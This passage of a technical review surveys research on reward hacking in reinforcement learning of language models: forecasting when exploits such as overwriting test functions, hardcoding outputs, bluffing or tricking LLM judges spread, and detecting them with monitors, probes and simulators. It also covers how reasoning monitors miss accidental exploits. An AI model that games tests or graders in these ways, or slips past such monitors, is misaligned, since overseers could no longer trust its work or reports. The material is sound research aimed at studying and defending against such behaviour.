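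The interquartile mean, which Sahu and Pandey use following Agarwal and colleagues (2021), can hide reward hacking that occurs in only a few runs. It discards the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest. This limits distortion by a few extreme scores, but for reward hacking those scores may be the finding. Whenever fewer than a quarter of the runs hack, the interquartile mean is the same as if none did. For example, if two of ten runs end with a hack rate of 90 percent and the other eight at zero, the mean is 18 percent, but the median and the interquartile mean are both zero.

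It also fails to describe outcomes that split more evenly. On Sahu and Pandey's hardest correction, about 40 percent of runs clustered near a success rate of 0.09 and 60 percent near 0.80. They rightly call the mean and standard deviation the wrong summary for such results, but the interquartile mean they report instead, 0.56, also falls between the clusters. They had earlier concluded, after 14 attempts without a success, that training couldn't teach the model this correction at all. They withdrew the claim when five new runs reached success rates of 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0 and 0.76.

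A formal test for two clusters can miss them when there are few runs, so it is still necessary to look at the individual runs. Sahu and Pandey used Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from having a single peak. The p-value was 0.38 with five runs and 0.07 with ten, both above the conventional 0.05 threshold, although the two clusters are obvious in the individual results.

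Bootstrap confidence intervals can also be misleading when no run hacks. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) averages the three test episodes within each of ten seeds, then calculates an interval by repeatedly resampling the ten averages. It uses this method instead of a normal approximation because many of its scores lie near 0 or 1. The method is sound for ordinary scores, but if all ten runs have a hack rate of zero, every resample is also all zeros. The interval then runs from zero to zero, even though the exact upper bound on p is 26 percent.

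### What to report

The most useful thing to publish is the hack rate of every run at every step. Ten thin lines fit on one plot and show how many runs hacked, when they started and whether any later stopped. Even without the plot, a reader can do the Kaplan-Meier calculation from a sentence such as "5 of 10 runs reached a hack rate of 50 percent within 400 steps, at steps 90, 120, 160, 200 and 260; two runs ended early, at steps 150 and 220", but not from an average with an error bar.

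The estimated onset time can depend on the thresholds used to define it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately put a bias into the reward to compare the proxy reward with a clean one. It tracked the gap between the two rewards and the shortcut behavior among high-scoring answers. For each of 12 pairs of thresholds chosen in advance, it found the first step at which both smoothed signals passed their thresholds, then took the most common of these steps as the onset. Choosing the thresholds in advance prevents researchers from picking whichever pair makes a method look best. Publishing the earliest and latest of the 12 steps as well would show how much the onset depends on the choice of thresholds.

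A report should also state what the seed controlled and what happened to runs that crashed or degenerated. In *WinDOM*, the seed determines which 8,000 prompts the model trains on, their order, and the sampling of rollouts, so its three runs vary more than three runs on identical prompts would. Without these details, another team can't tell whether its own runs follow the same recipe and can be added to the count.

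## Can an exploit be predicted before training starts?

All the estimates so far require runs of the recipe in question. A team choosing among recipes would rather know in advance which is likely to produce a hacking model. The most thorough attempt at such a prediction is SimHack, a simulator that Deng and colleagues built from their 325 training runs. It uses low-compute runs of a small model to predict t50 for a larger model, under recipes that were not used to build the simulator.

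### The runs behind the simulator

The 325 runs cover 33 recipes, two sizes of Qwen3 (0.6 and 4 billion parameters) and two loopholes. In 305 of the runs, the model can overwrite run_tests(). The recipes for these runs vary the choice and order of the problems, the number of rollouts per prompt, the learning rate and the KL penalty.

The other 20 runs use a loophole called LAZY. The prompt shows a few example tests and asks for the most minimalist code that passes them. Passing those examples earns full reward, so a model can memorize the expected outputs. A rollout counts as a hack only if it passes every visible example and none of the hidden tests, which excludes flawed algorithms that happen to pass the examples and some of the hidden tests.

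The dataset labels each of its more than 19 million rollouts as correct, hacking or other. The simulator tracks only these three labels.

### How the simulator works

SimHack describes each prompt by three probabilities, one for each label, and leaves out the model's weights. It takes the starting probabilities from answers the model gives before training. For the overwriting loophole, Deng and colleagues collected 1,024 such answers per prompt.

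At each simulated step, the program takes the recipe's prompts for that step and draws a label for every rollout from the prompt's current probabilities. A group of 16 rollouts might contain one hack, one correct answer and 14 failures. The program scores each rollout against its group, as GRPO does. It then adjusts the probabilities of every prompt, including those that weren't in the step, so a hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on the others.

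The adjustment works on a logarithmic scale. Each prompt has an offset for hacking and another for correct answers, both starting at zero:

new offset = (1 + ηA) × old offset + ηb

Here η follows the recipe's learning rate. The multiplicative effect A strengthens or weakens a change that has already begun, and the additive effect b can start a new one. Both depend on the behaviors the program has just sampled and the prompts it used. The actual program also smooths the updates over several steps.

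Suppose a prompt starts with 10 percent correct answers, 0.1 percent hacks and 89.9 percent failures, and only the hacking offset changes. An offset of 2 multiplies the odds of a hack relative to a failure by e², or about 7.4, which raises the hack rate to 0.7 percent. An offset of 7 raises it to 52 percent.

The researchers learn the effects by fitting the simulator to a few real runs, called reference runs. They choose the values that make the observed labels most likely, then simulate a new recipe many times. Each simulation draws different rollouts, so the result is a distribution of t50.

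In these simulations, all the variation between runs of one recipe comes from sampling rollouts. Real runs also differ in their LoRA starting values and in rounding. Omitting these differences may not matter much, because one source of randomness can produce nearly as much divergence as several together.

The fitted effects also show which prompts are most likely to spread hacking to others. Among rollouts in the LAZY runs that passed only the examples, flawed algorithms were common and blatant hardcoding was much rarer. But hardcoding eventually took over, and the three highest-ranked prompts all had rollouts that used it. One of these rollouts returned the right number for three particular grid sizes and zero for everything else.

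### The main test

Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same random prompt order. They simulated 100 runs for each of eight recipes for the 4-billion-parameter model, and trained that model ten times with each recipe for comparison.

They compared the simulator with running the target recipe a few times, using five of each recipe's ten real runs to predict the other five. The table shows the error in the median t50 and a second measure that concerns early onsets.

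| Recipe for the larger model | Median error, SimHack | Median error, five real runs | Early-onset loss, SimHack | Early-onset loss, five real runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Random order, first shuffle | 13.3% | 16.9% | 0.062 | 0.113 |
| Random order, second shuffle | 13.8% | 27.9% | 0.156 | 0.105 |
| Most hackable prompts first | 7.9% | 27.4% | 0.060 | 0.067 |
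| Most hackable prompts last | 18.1% | 44.5% | 0.149 | 0.276 |
| Easiest prompts first | 9.5% | 8.8% | 0.035 | 0.027 |
| 32 rollouts per prompt | 19.3% | 40.3% | 0.144 | 0.038 |
| 64 rollouts per prompt | 8.5% | 22.3% | 0.023 | 0.037 |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% | 0.079 | 0.083 |

SimHack was also better at ranking the recipes from earliest to latest onset. Its rank correlation with the real order was 0.85, compared with 0.67 for five real runs.

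The zeros in the first row probably mean that none of the ten runs reached t50. Since such runs count as reaching onset at their last step, any method that predicts no onset gets a perfect score. Such a prediction is correct about whether the recipe leads to hacking, but it doesn't test how well the method predicts timing. Excluding this recipe, the average errors are 12.9 and 26.9 percent.

The comparison understates the accuracy of five real runs. When ten runs are split in two, if one half has unusually late onsets, the other has the early ones, so the two medians tend to fall on opposite sides of the middle. With averages, the gap between the halves would be exactly twice the distance from either half to the average of all ten. A method that always guessed the middle of the ten runs would therefore have about half the error of the five-run method, and SimHack's error is also about half.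 So SimHack did roughly as well as this test can measure, but that doesn't mean it is twice as accurate as five real runs at finding a recipe's true median.

The early-onset measure scores predictions of the step by which a fifth of the runs have reached t50. A prediction that is 10 percent too late adds 0.08 to the loss, while one that is 10 percent too early adds only 0.02, because overestimating the safe period is more dangerous. SimHack barely beat predictions based on five real runs on this measure, and its whole advantage came from the recipe that puts the most hackable prompts last. On the other seven recipes, the five real runs did better, with an average loss of 0.055 against SimHack's 0.069. The evidence that SimHack can predict a typical run is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it can predict the runs that start hacking early.

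### Task order and rollouts per prompt

Many teams train on easy problems first. In these experiments, reward hacking began earlier with that order than with many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this happens because the hard problems are left for the end, where few correct answers compete with the hacks.

They also used SimHack to look for safer orders. They designed orders by hand to delay hacking, picked the four that did best in simulation, and trained the larger model on them. On average, hacking began 96.6 percent later than with four ordinary orders, and the share of correct answers without hacking, measured before onset, was 4.7 percent higher in relative terms. Across all eight orders, the rank correlation between simulated and real onset was 0.79.

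It's harder to say how much of the delay is due to the simulator, because the designs were already meant to delay hacking. A fair test would also need runs of the designs that SimHack rejected. The four ordinary orders included the easy-first one, so the gain over a plain random shuffle could differ from 96.6 percent. Also, t50 counts hacks among the rollouts of a single step, so an order that spreads out the most hackable prompts could keep every step below one half without making the model less likely to hack any given prompt. Testing each checkpoint on the same fixed set of prompts would show whether the model had become less likely to hack.

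Onset also came earlier when the model made 32 or 64 attempts at each prompt instead of 16. Each step still used 16 prompts, so the total number of rollouts grew too. At the starting rate of 0.09 percent, 3,200 groups of 16 attempts would include about 46 groups with at least one attempted hack, and 3,200 groups of 64 would include about 179.

The result can differ when the total number of attempts is fixed. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a puzzle in which the usual tool sometimes stops working and the model has to switch to another. With 102,400 attempts per run, models learned to switch in nine of ten runs when the group size was 4 or 16, but in only one of ten when it was 256. A second success in the same group adds little, so large groups waste attempts when successes cluster on a few problems. When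 successes are rare and evenly spread, they seldom share a group, so regrouping the same number of attempts would hardly change how many groups contain a success.

### Does the starting hack rate predict onset?

Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher hack rate before training can take longer to reach t50. In Prime Intellect's keyword experiments, more common words generally spread sooner. Prime Intellect changed the rewarded word while keeping the model, prompt and bonus size the same. Deng and colleagues compared different starting models and recipes, so how strongly training selected for hacking could also vary, which may explain why the results seem to conflict.

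Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how the company Reflection trained its open-weight model Beam, gives a formula that includes both factors:

change in log-odds per step ≈ 2c × g × h(1 − h)

Here h is the share of rollouts that show a behavior, and c is a constant that depends on the training setup. The behavior's selective advantage, g, is how much its reward exceeds that of the alternatives, in within-group standard deviations. The formula follows from the average advantages in GRPO, which are g(1 − h) for rollouts with the behavior and −gh for the rest. Multiplying each advantage by the share of rollouts that get it gives a push of gh(1 − h) toward the behavior and an equal push away from the alternatives, and these two pushes together produce the 2 in the formula.

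Prime Intellect's words all earned the same bonus, so g was probably similar for the rare words and the starting rate determined their order. When Prime Intellect changed only the scoring of the visible task, the time to reach one half still varied by a factor of two.

In the constant-selection model of the logistic curve, a modest difference in selection strength can outweigh a much larger difference in starting rate. A model that starts at 0.09 percent with a selection strength of 0.07 reaches t50 at step 100, while one that starts at 0.9 percent with a selection strength of 0.03 reaches it at step 157. Under constant selection, a tenfold higher starting rate is canceled by selection that is one-third weaker. Reflection's formula gives the starting rate more weight because growth is slower while the behavior is rare, so selection would have to be about ten times weaker to cancel the same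 difference.

Reflection fitted the constant on a single completed run and predicted how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 other runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for predictions based only on the best reward the starting model could reach in several attempts. Reflection also reports that the formula correctly predicted whether various unwanted behaviors would grow or shrink under different rewards, and used it to design changes that suppressed unnecessary formatting.

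The correlation of 0.79 is with gains in reward, not the onset of hacking. The method also measures h and g from a few dozen groups of rollouts before training, which is enough for a common habit but not for a rare exploit. With 36 groups of 16 rollouts, for example, a team would have about a 60 percent chance of seeing no attempts to overwrite the tests.

Results from supervised fine-tuning give another reason to be cautious about relying on the starting rate. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict which of 16 kinds of misbehavior would increase after a model trained on a given dataset. It scored forecasts by the chance that a case where the misbehavior increased would rank above one where it didn't, so random guessing scores 0.5. A model's own rate of misbehavior before training scored only 0.41. The full method, in which a language model also read the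 training data for signs of harmful patterns, scored 0.80. The paper doesn't test this method on reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own training data, so there is no fixed dataset to read.

### Which exploit comes first

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied which flaw a run will exploit when its reward has several. They used language-model judges that grade answers to math problems. Some judges accept an answer that consists only of "{" or "Thought process:". The researchers multiplied how often the starting model produces each such pattern by how often the judge accepts it, and called the product exposure. Exposure times the 256 rollouts in a step gives the expected number of rewarded hacks per step.

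The model they trained, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced these patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers planted 14 patterns at different rates through a short round of fine-tuning. They then ran GRPO with the judge as the only reward. They counted exploitation as having begun when a pattern's share of successful hacks in tests rose by at least 5 percentage points and stayed there at the next test, a much lower threshold than t50.

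Hacking took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern to spread was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often spread first in six of these runs, and the pattern the model produced most often spread first in only two. All 12 hacked runs were among the 21 that combined planted patterns with hard problems. The 12 runs on easy problems showed no exploitation, although the judges accepted the patterns equally often there. An accepted hack got an advantage about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones, because fewer honest answers in its group earned the reward.

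Runs with different seeds in the main experiment also had different planting rates, so they weren't repeats of one recipe. In a smaller experiment that came closer to this, Lyu and colleagues planted just two patterns in each of three setups, trained two seeds per setup, and recorded their predictions beforehand. In all six runs, the predicted pattern came first, within the predicted range of steps.

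Exposure doesn't predict which exploit a run ends with. In one of the three setups, both seeds used nearly the same recipe and first learned to claim that advanced algorithms had confirmed the answer. One kept this exploit, while the other switched to claiming that the answer followed from certain theorems, which the judge accepted more often. In the seed that didn't switch, the theorem claim had disappeared from the model's answers before it could take over.

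### Whether a run takes off at all

SimHack's published scores concern when runs hack. The puzzle experiments come closer to forecasting the probability that a given run discovers a rare behavior, although the behavior was a useful switch of tools, not a hack. Most of the 210 runs learned to switch for either none of the nine types of obstacle (138 runs) or all nine (53 runs). The other 19 learned to switch for some types.

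Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used the expected number of successful groups to predict whether a run would learn to switch tools. A group is successful if at least one attempt in it switches tools and wins. As with the discovery of an exploit, the chance of this follows from the chance per attempt. Adding up these chances over all the groups in a run gives the expected number, which can be calculated before training starts. Across 400 runs, the share that learned to switch rose smoothly with this number. Runs with about 10 expected successful groups had a one-in-ten chance of learning to switch, those with 35 had even odds, and those with 80 had a nine-in-ten chance.

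The forecast is a probability, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues note that when the odds are near even, the outcome of a single run is a matter of luck. With the recipe used on the easier LeetCode problems, six of ten runs hacked. For a recipe like that, someone forecasting before training could probably predict only that about 60 percent of seeds will hack, not which ones.

The figure of 35 doesn't carry over to other settings. A lower learning rate or a simpler optimizer doubled or tripled the number of successful groups needed. A single curve fitted to 13 versions of the recipe could predict a version that lay between the others, but not one with a lower learning rate or a new model size. A team would have to find the threshold for its own environment through repeated runs.

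### What a forecast needs in advance

SimHack similarly requires reference runs from the same environment. Its prompts must also come from the same pool, because it fits separate effects for each prompt. In each published test, the reference and target runs also shared a loophole. For LAZY, for example, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to five small-model runs and compared it with five large-model runs. No one has tested whether effects learned from one loophole would help with another.

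The reference runs need fairly little compute. Ten runs of the small model took about 133 hours of A100 processor time, less than three runs of the large one. Measuring the starting probabilities requires about a million rollouts (1,024 answers to each of 992 problems), roughly 20 times as many as a 200-step run generates. But this step involves no training, and a team can reuse the results for every recipe with the same starting model.

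Even a million rollouts are too few to estimate the rate of a very rare exploit accurately. If an exploit appears once in a million answers, the sample will contain no examples of it for nearly every prompt. SimHack can't work with a probability of zero, so it substitutes a small positive number. If that number were one in 10,000, the simulated model would start out hacking about 100 times too often, and the predicted onset would depend mostly on the substitute. The successful tests involved exploits common enough to measure.

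All of these methods also need a way to recognize the exploit. SimHack has to label each reference rollout, and Lyu and colleagues had detectors for 14 patterns that earlier studies had described. Rollouts that exploit a flaw nobody has noticed would be labeled "correct" or "other", and the forecast for the known exploits could still look reassuring.

A team can look for unknown flaws before training by attacking the grader. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes a tool that feeds unusual outputs to a grader and compares its verdicts with those of a stricter one. The tool targets errors such as accepting the first number in an answer regardless of what follows. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit that explicitly instructed three frontier models to hack 1,860 tasks without showing them the grader's code. The models succeeded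 on 409 tasks (22 percent).

That 22 percent is the share of tasks with a flaw that a capable model can find when told to look, not the share of training runs that would learn to hack. A weaker model in training, without that instruction, might almost never attempt the same exploits, so a team would still have to measure how often its own model attempts each one. The audit also found several different exploits for the same tasks, so after fixing one flaw, the team would need to search again before relying on a new forecast.

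## Can an exploit be detected early in a run, before it spreads?

A forecast made before training gives every seed of a recipe the same probability of hacking. Once a run is under way, its checkpoints might show whether that run is heading toward an exploit. Sampling answers from a checkpoint and counting the exploits takes too many answers when the exploit is rare, as with measuring a starting rate.

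Researchers have tried to make rare exploits easier to sample, and they have looked for other changes that come before hacking. Either approach can warn of hacking only if its signal differs between runs of the same recipe that later hack and those that don't, and few studies have tested this.

### Importance sampling with generated reasoning

In 2026, EleutherAI tested a method it calls reasoning interpolation. The method assumes that a reasoning model usually thinks about how to exploit a problem before doing so. If so, giving the model the start of such reasoning should make exploits much more common, and researchers can correct for this help afterwards.

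The researchers first fine-tune a copy of the model, called the donor, on coding problems paired with exploits, with no reasoning in between. They then let the donor reason before answering. Because the fine-tuning data contained no reasoning, the donor still reasons much like the original model, but its reasoning often leads to an exploit. The researchers take the first few words of this reasoning, use them to start the reasoning of the model under study, and let that model finish the answer.

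Each exploit that results is weighted by how likely the model was to write that beginning without help:

estimated exploit rate = average of [E × p(prefix) / q(prefix)]

Here E is 1 if the answer contains an exploit and 0 if not, p(prefix) is the probability that the model under study would write the prefix, and q(prefix) is the probability that the donor would. Suppose the donor is 10,000 times as likely as the model to write each prefix, and 20 percent of the completed answers contain exploits. The estimated exploit rate is then 0.2 × 0.0001, or one in 50,000. A hundred answers would be enough for this estimate, while counting exploits directly would take tens of thousands.

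The formula gives the right answer on average, provided the donor can generate every prefix that the model can, but a single estimate can still be far too low. If most of the model's exploits start with prefixes that the donor almost never generates, nearly every experiment will miss them, and the rare experiment that includes them will give them a very large weight.

Longer prefixes produce more exploits but make this problem worse. At the first checkpoint, a five-word prefix from the donor led to an exploit 4.1 percent of the time. A 100-word prefix did so 18.6 percent of the time, but the model was much less likely to write it by itself.

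To test the method, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 14 types of exploit and then evaluated the model on others. Each test problem included a hint about its flaw. The table compares the method's estimates with a direct count of exploits in ordinary answers.

| Checkpoint | Exploit rate, direct count | Exploit rate, importance sampling | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0.0000003% | about 100,000 times too low |
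| 6 | 0.30% | 0.005% | 60 times too low |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0.000005% | 90,000 times too low |
| 25 | 1.1% | 0.031% | 35 times too low |
| 44 | 6.6% | 1.2% | 5.5 times too low |
| 76 | 35% | 140% | 4 times too high |
| 100 | 44% | 110% | 2.5 times too high |
| 228 | 61% | 110% | 1.8 times too high |

The early estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. Some later estimates exceed 100 percent, which is possible because a weight can be greater than 1. The direct count at checkpoint 1 is based on only two or three exploits in about 10,000 answers, but even the low end of its 95 percent interval is thousands of times higher than the estimate.

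With an error this large, the estimate cannot be used to certify that a run is safe. At the true rate for checkpoint 1, a run with 51,200 rollouts would contain about 15 exploits. At the estimated rate, there would be about one exploit in 6,500 such runs.

### Early exploits without exploit reasoning

The estimates failed mainly because the method's starting assumption was wrong early in training. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind successful exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". The reasoning contained no such words for three of the four exploits at checkpoint 6, 35 of 56 at checkpoint 15, and only 32 of 192 at checkpoint 44. A word search can miss exploit reasoning phrased in other ways, so the true shares without such reasoning may be somewhat lower.

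Most early exploits therefore looked accidental. The model reasoned normally and wrote code that happened to trigger the flaw. The donor's prefixes begin with the intention to exploit, so they rarely lead to accidental exploits of this kind.

GRPO reinforces an accidental exploit as strongly as a deliberate one with the same reward, so an exploit could start to spread before the model mentions it in its reasoning. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning during reinforcement learning could therefore miss the exploit at this stage.

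### Predicting which exploits will emerge

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. EleutherAI tried to predict which types of exploit would appear in more than 10 percent of answers at some point in training, scoring each type by how steeply its estimate rose over the first two or three checkpoints. The AUC, which is the chance that a type that later emerged scored higher than one that did not, was 0.90 at the first cutoff and 1.00 at the second. With prefixes written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of the donor, it was 0.27 and 0.52.

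The perfect score is much weaker evidence than it sounds. It covers only 16 cases, eight types of exploit in each of two models. Six of the eight types emerged in the model fine-tuned on exploits, and none emerged in the control, which was fine-tuned on ordinary coding and mathematics data.

An AUC compares every case that emerged with every case that did not, which gives 60 pairs here. In 48 of them, the case that did not emerge comes from the control model. A score that only separated the model trained on exploits from the control would rank those 48 pairs correctly and, by chance, half of the other 12, for an AUC of 54/60, or 0.90.

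The second cutoff adds some evidence, because the two types that failed to emerge in the exploit-trained model also had its two lowest scores, which would happen by chance one time in 28. But the early estimates were often based on ten or fewer successful exploits, and the overall estimate fell a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15 while the true rate rose.

EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning partly because it allowed more experiments and gave a more predictable learning curve. But it is a poor way to study why some seeds find an exploit and others don't, because a model trained directly on exploits doesn't have to discover them. EleutherAI acknowledges that it is an open question whether the trend still predicts hacking when clean and hacking outcomes come from the same training distribution.

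### A model's understanding of its grader

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for an earlier change, in the model's ability to understand its grader. They call this ability PRIME. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on 3,200 programming problems, with a reward based on an incomplete set of tests. The tests had much the same three loopholes as those in the UK AI Security Institute's experiments, including one that let a solution exit early.

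At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model the same set of wrong solutions that pass the flawed tests. They asked the model whether each solution solves the task, whether a limited grader would accept it, and how the solution could pass while failing the task. Two other language models scored the replies from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of solutions for which the replies to all three questions scored at least 4.

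The model began to judge correctness at about step 27, to predict the grader's verdict at step 47 and to explain exploits at step 103. Sustained hacking, defined as a hack rate of at least 25 percent in two consecutive evaluations, began at about step 164. The combined PRIME score passed 0.35 at about step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began.

The researchers also took 200 checkpoints from before onset and grouped them by PRIME score and current hack rate. The table shows each group's average hack rate 20 steps later.

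| PRIME score | Current hack rate below 5% | Current hack rate 5–15% | Current hack rate 15–30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

Checkpoints with almost no hacking but a high PRIME score later hacked more than checkpoints that already hacked 15 to 30 percent of the time but had a low score. The current hack rate therefore can't fully explain how much a checkpoint hacks later.

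However, the number of training steps might explain this result. The PRIME score rises during training, so among checkpoints with little hacking, those with high scores are probably later and closer to the start of hacking. If most runs start hacking at about the same step, the step number alone would also predict hacking. To rule this out, the researchers would need to compare runs at the same step. They don't report results for separate seeds, or how often the score rose in a run that never started hacking.

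One of their experiments shows how a false alarm could arise. At about step 180, they switched a hacking model to a reward based on the complete tests. Its hack rate fell from 40 to 6 percent within 20 steps and then to 3 percent, but its PRIME score stayed near 0.73. An alarm set at 0.35 would have stayed on throughout.

The warning would still have given some information, because hacking returned within 22 steps when the researchers restored the flawed reward. The score seems to measure whether a model could hack if the reward allowed it. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds might both acquire that ability, even if only one goes on to hack.

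Beigi and colleagues also found directions in the model's internal activations that track the three abilities, and these rose a few steps before the model's replies changed. But they derived the directions from a checkpoint at step 200, after hacking had taken hold, so a team would need one hacked run before it could use this method to monitor another.

### Signals in logs, activations and gradients

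Training logs can reveal hacking without access to the model's internals. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested this on six runs with a known bias in the reward. The best detector was a language-model agent that compared early and late answers, guessed what the shortcut was, and then searched for the training step where it took hold. Its estimates of that step were off by an average of 20 steps.

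The agent dated the hacking from the log of the whole run, including the steps after onset, so it did not give advance warning. Simpler monitors that read the model's reasoning at fixed steps missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Another detector, a coding agent running Claude Haiku, placed one onset at step 158, when the reference was step 460. Hacking emerged in all six runs, and the researchers didn't test the detectors on their two settings without hacking, so the results give no false-alarm rate for clean runs.

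The same study found a simple signal in the first 60 steps, before hacking began in any of the six runs. The researchers measured whether the biased feature, such as praising one's own answer, occurred more often in good answers than in bad ones. Hacking began earlier for biases with higher odds ratios. On an instruction-following dataset, the ratios for three biases were 0.53, 0.86 and 1.09, and hacking began at steps 478, 301 and 116, respectively. The order was the same on a health dataset. This pattern fits the Price equation, but it compares different biases rather than seeds of one recipe.

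Other methods classify individual answers:

- *Reasoning effort.* *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) measures how early in its reasoning a model could already earn the reward. Exploits tend to need less reasoning than honest solutions. The method found unknown loopholes during training, though an honest model that gets better at a task might also need less reasoning.
- *Gradients.* Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, compute how each answer would change the model's weights if the model trained on it, then sort the answers into two clusters. The method scored about 80 percent on F1, which combines missed hacks and false flags, at checkpoints where hacking was present but not dominant. It did worse once more than 90 percent of answers were hacks, because the clustering favors groups of similar size. Very rare hacks would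 probably cause the same problem.
- *Activations.* Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained a classifier on a model fine-tuned to hack and a harmless one. It also recognized hacking in models fine-tuned on mixtures of the two kinds of data.

These methods could help a team count hacks that are hard to see in the text. They detect hacks that the model already produces, so they don't show whether a run with almost no hacks will later have many. Reward variance within groups is an even later signal, since in Prime Intellect's keyword experiments it peaked at about the time the behavior took off.

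### Seeds that look alike before they diverge

The most direct evidence about seeds comes from *Honesty Is a Race*, by Bottman and Oblomkov (2026). They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic problems that ask whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. When it doesn't follow, the model can bluff by claiming that it does, which always earns a fixed reward. It can also answer honestly and list everything that does follow, which earns a larger reward if a checker accepts the list. Bluffing spreads if it earns more reward on average than answering honestly, but the model may get good enough at honest answers to reverse this.

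In one training recipe, an honest attempt initially earned 93 percent as much reward on average as a bluff. Two runs with different seeds matched in honesty and in the accuracy of their honest attempts through step 30. Honesty later recovered in only one of them. It had first fallen further in that run, so an alarm based on falling honesty would have picked out the wrong run.

With the ratio at 95 percent, all four seeds fell to between 6 and 48 percent honest, then recovered to between 68 and 85 percent. An alarm meant to predict how the runs would end, and set to go off below 50 percent, would have been wrong all four times.

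Bottman and Oblomkov could predict the probability of recovery better than the outcome of a single run. Their simulation gave a seed at the 93 percent ratio a 15 to 59 percent chance of recovering within 100 steps. Chance later in training can still decide such a run, which limits how well any early signal can predict the outcome. In the invented forking example, even a perfect reading of the four checkpoints at step 50 could only give probabilities between 20 and 80 percent.

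A monitor can also go out of date during training. Before reinforcement learning, a probe fitted to the model's activations could tell whether a problem's goal followed from its facts. In ten models that had learned to bluff, the probe still ranked the two kinds of problem well. But with its original cutoff, it misclassified 55 to 98 percent of the problems where the goal did not follow, in line with the models' false answers.

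### How many alarms would be false

Even a low error rate produces many errors over a run. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as detectors of reward hacking. At the same threshold, the detectors wrongly flagged between 2.2 and 35.3 percent of clean answers.

Even a false positive rate of 2.2 percent would produce about 5.6 false flags in a step with 256 clean rollouts. At its starting rate of 0.09 percent, the LeetCode exploit would add only 0.23 real attempts per step, so about 24 of every 25 flags would be false.

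A team could instead wait for a step with at least 13 flags. If the detector's errors were independent, about 62 percent of clean 200-step runs would still have such a step by chance. Requiring two in a row would reduce that to about half a percent. On the logistic curve for the LeetCode exploit, a detector that caught every hack would average 13 flags at about step 50, well before t50 at step 100. More elaborate signals should have to outperform this simple count.

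A real detector's errors are unlikely to be independent. If it wrongly flags a harmless habit as hacking, and that habit spreads during training, the number of flags could stay high for many steps in a row.

The value of an alarm also depends on how many runs would develop a reward hack without intervention. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) provides realistic error rates, though it monitored checkpoints for a broader kind of misbehavior. One of its comparison methods, based on a direction in the model's activations, missed 3.7 percent of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 25.5 percent of safe ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 runs, on the assumption that an alarm for reward hacking would make errors on whole runs as often as this method did on checkpoints.

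| Per-run probability of hacking | Hacking runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 252 | 4% |
| 5% | 48 | 242 | 17% |
| 20% | 193 | 204 | 49% |
| 60% | 578 | 102 | 85% |

When 1 percent of runs hack, a team that stopped every flagged run would lose 252 clean runs for every ten bad ones it stopped. The alarm could still be useful if the team inspected flagged runs more closely instead of stopping them. When there is no alarm, the probability that a run will hack falls from 1 percent to about 0.05 percent.

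To interpret an alarm this way, a team needs to estimate the per-run probability, either from repeated runs or from a simulator like the one Deng and colleagues built. It also needs the false-alarm rate for its own recipe, which takes many clean runs to measure. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 2 percent would take 149 clean runs without a false alarm. If there were no false alarms in the four clean runs on the easier LeetCode problems, that would show only that the rate is below 53 percent.

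## How can rare training outcomes be made common enough to study?

If 1 run in 1,000 ends in a hack, a team needs 2,995 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. Each run of the larger model took Deng and colleagues 49 hours of processor time, so 2,995 runs would take about 147,000 hours. Researchers can avoid doing so many runs by planting the exploit before training, by changing training so that the model is more likely to find it, or by measuring common events and extrapolating to rare ones.

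These methods answer different questions, which are easier to see when the risk is written as a product:

P(harm) = P(discovery) × P(harm given discovery)

Discovery means the model samples the exploit at least once during the run. Harm is whatever outcome the team worries about, such as a run that reaches t50 or a finished model that sabotages its monitors. The formula assumes that this harm can't happen without the exploit.

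By planting an exploit, a team can estimate how often harm follows once a model knows the exploit, but not how often models discover it. Suppose a team plants an exploit in ten runs and eight of them end in harm. The estimate of P(harm given discovery) is 80 percent, with an exact interval from 44 to 97 percent. If only 2 percent of ordinary runs would discover the exploit, the risk for an ordinary run is 1.6 percent, and using 80 percent instead would overstate it 50-fold. More planted runs wouldn't show how often models discover the exploit, because the team gives it to the model in every one.

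Planting is most useful for exploits that most runs would never sample, unlike the LeetCode exploit, which nearly every run samples early.

### Planting with worked examples

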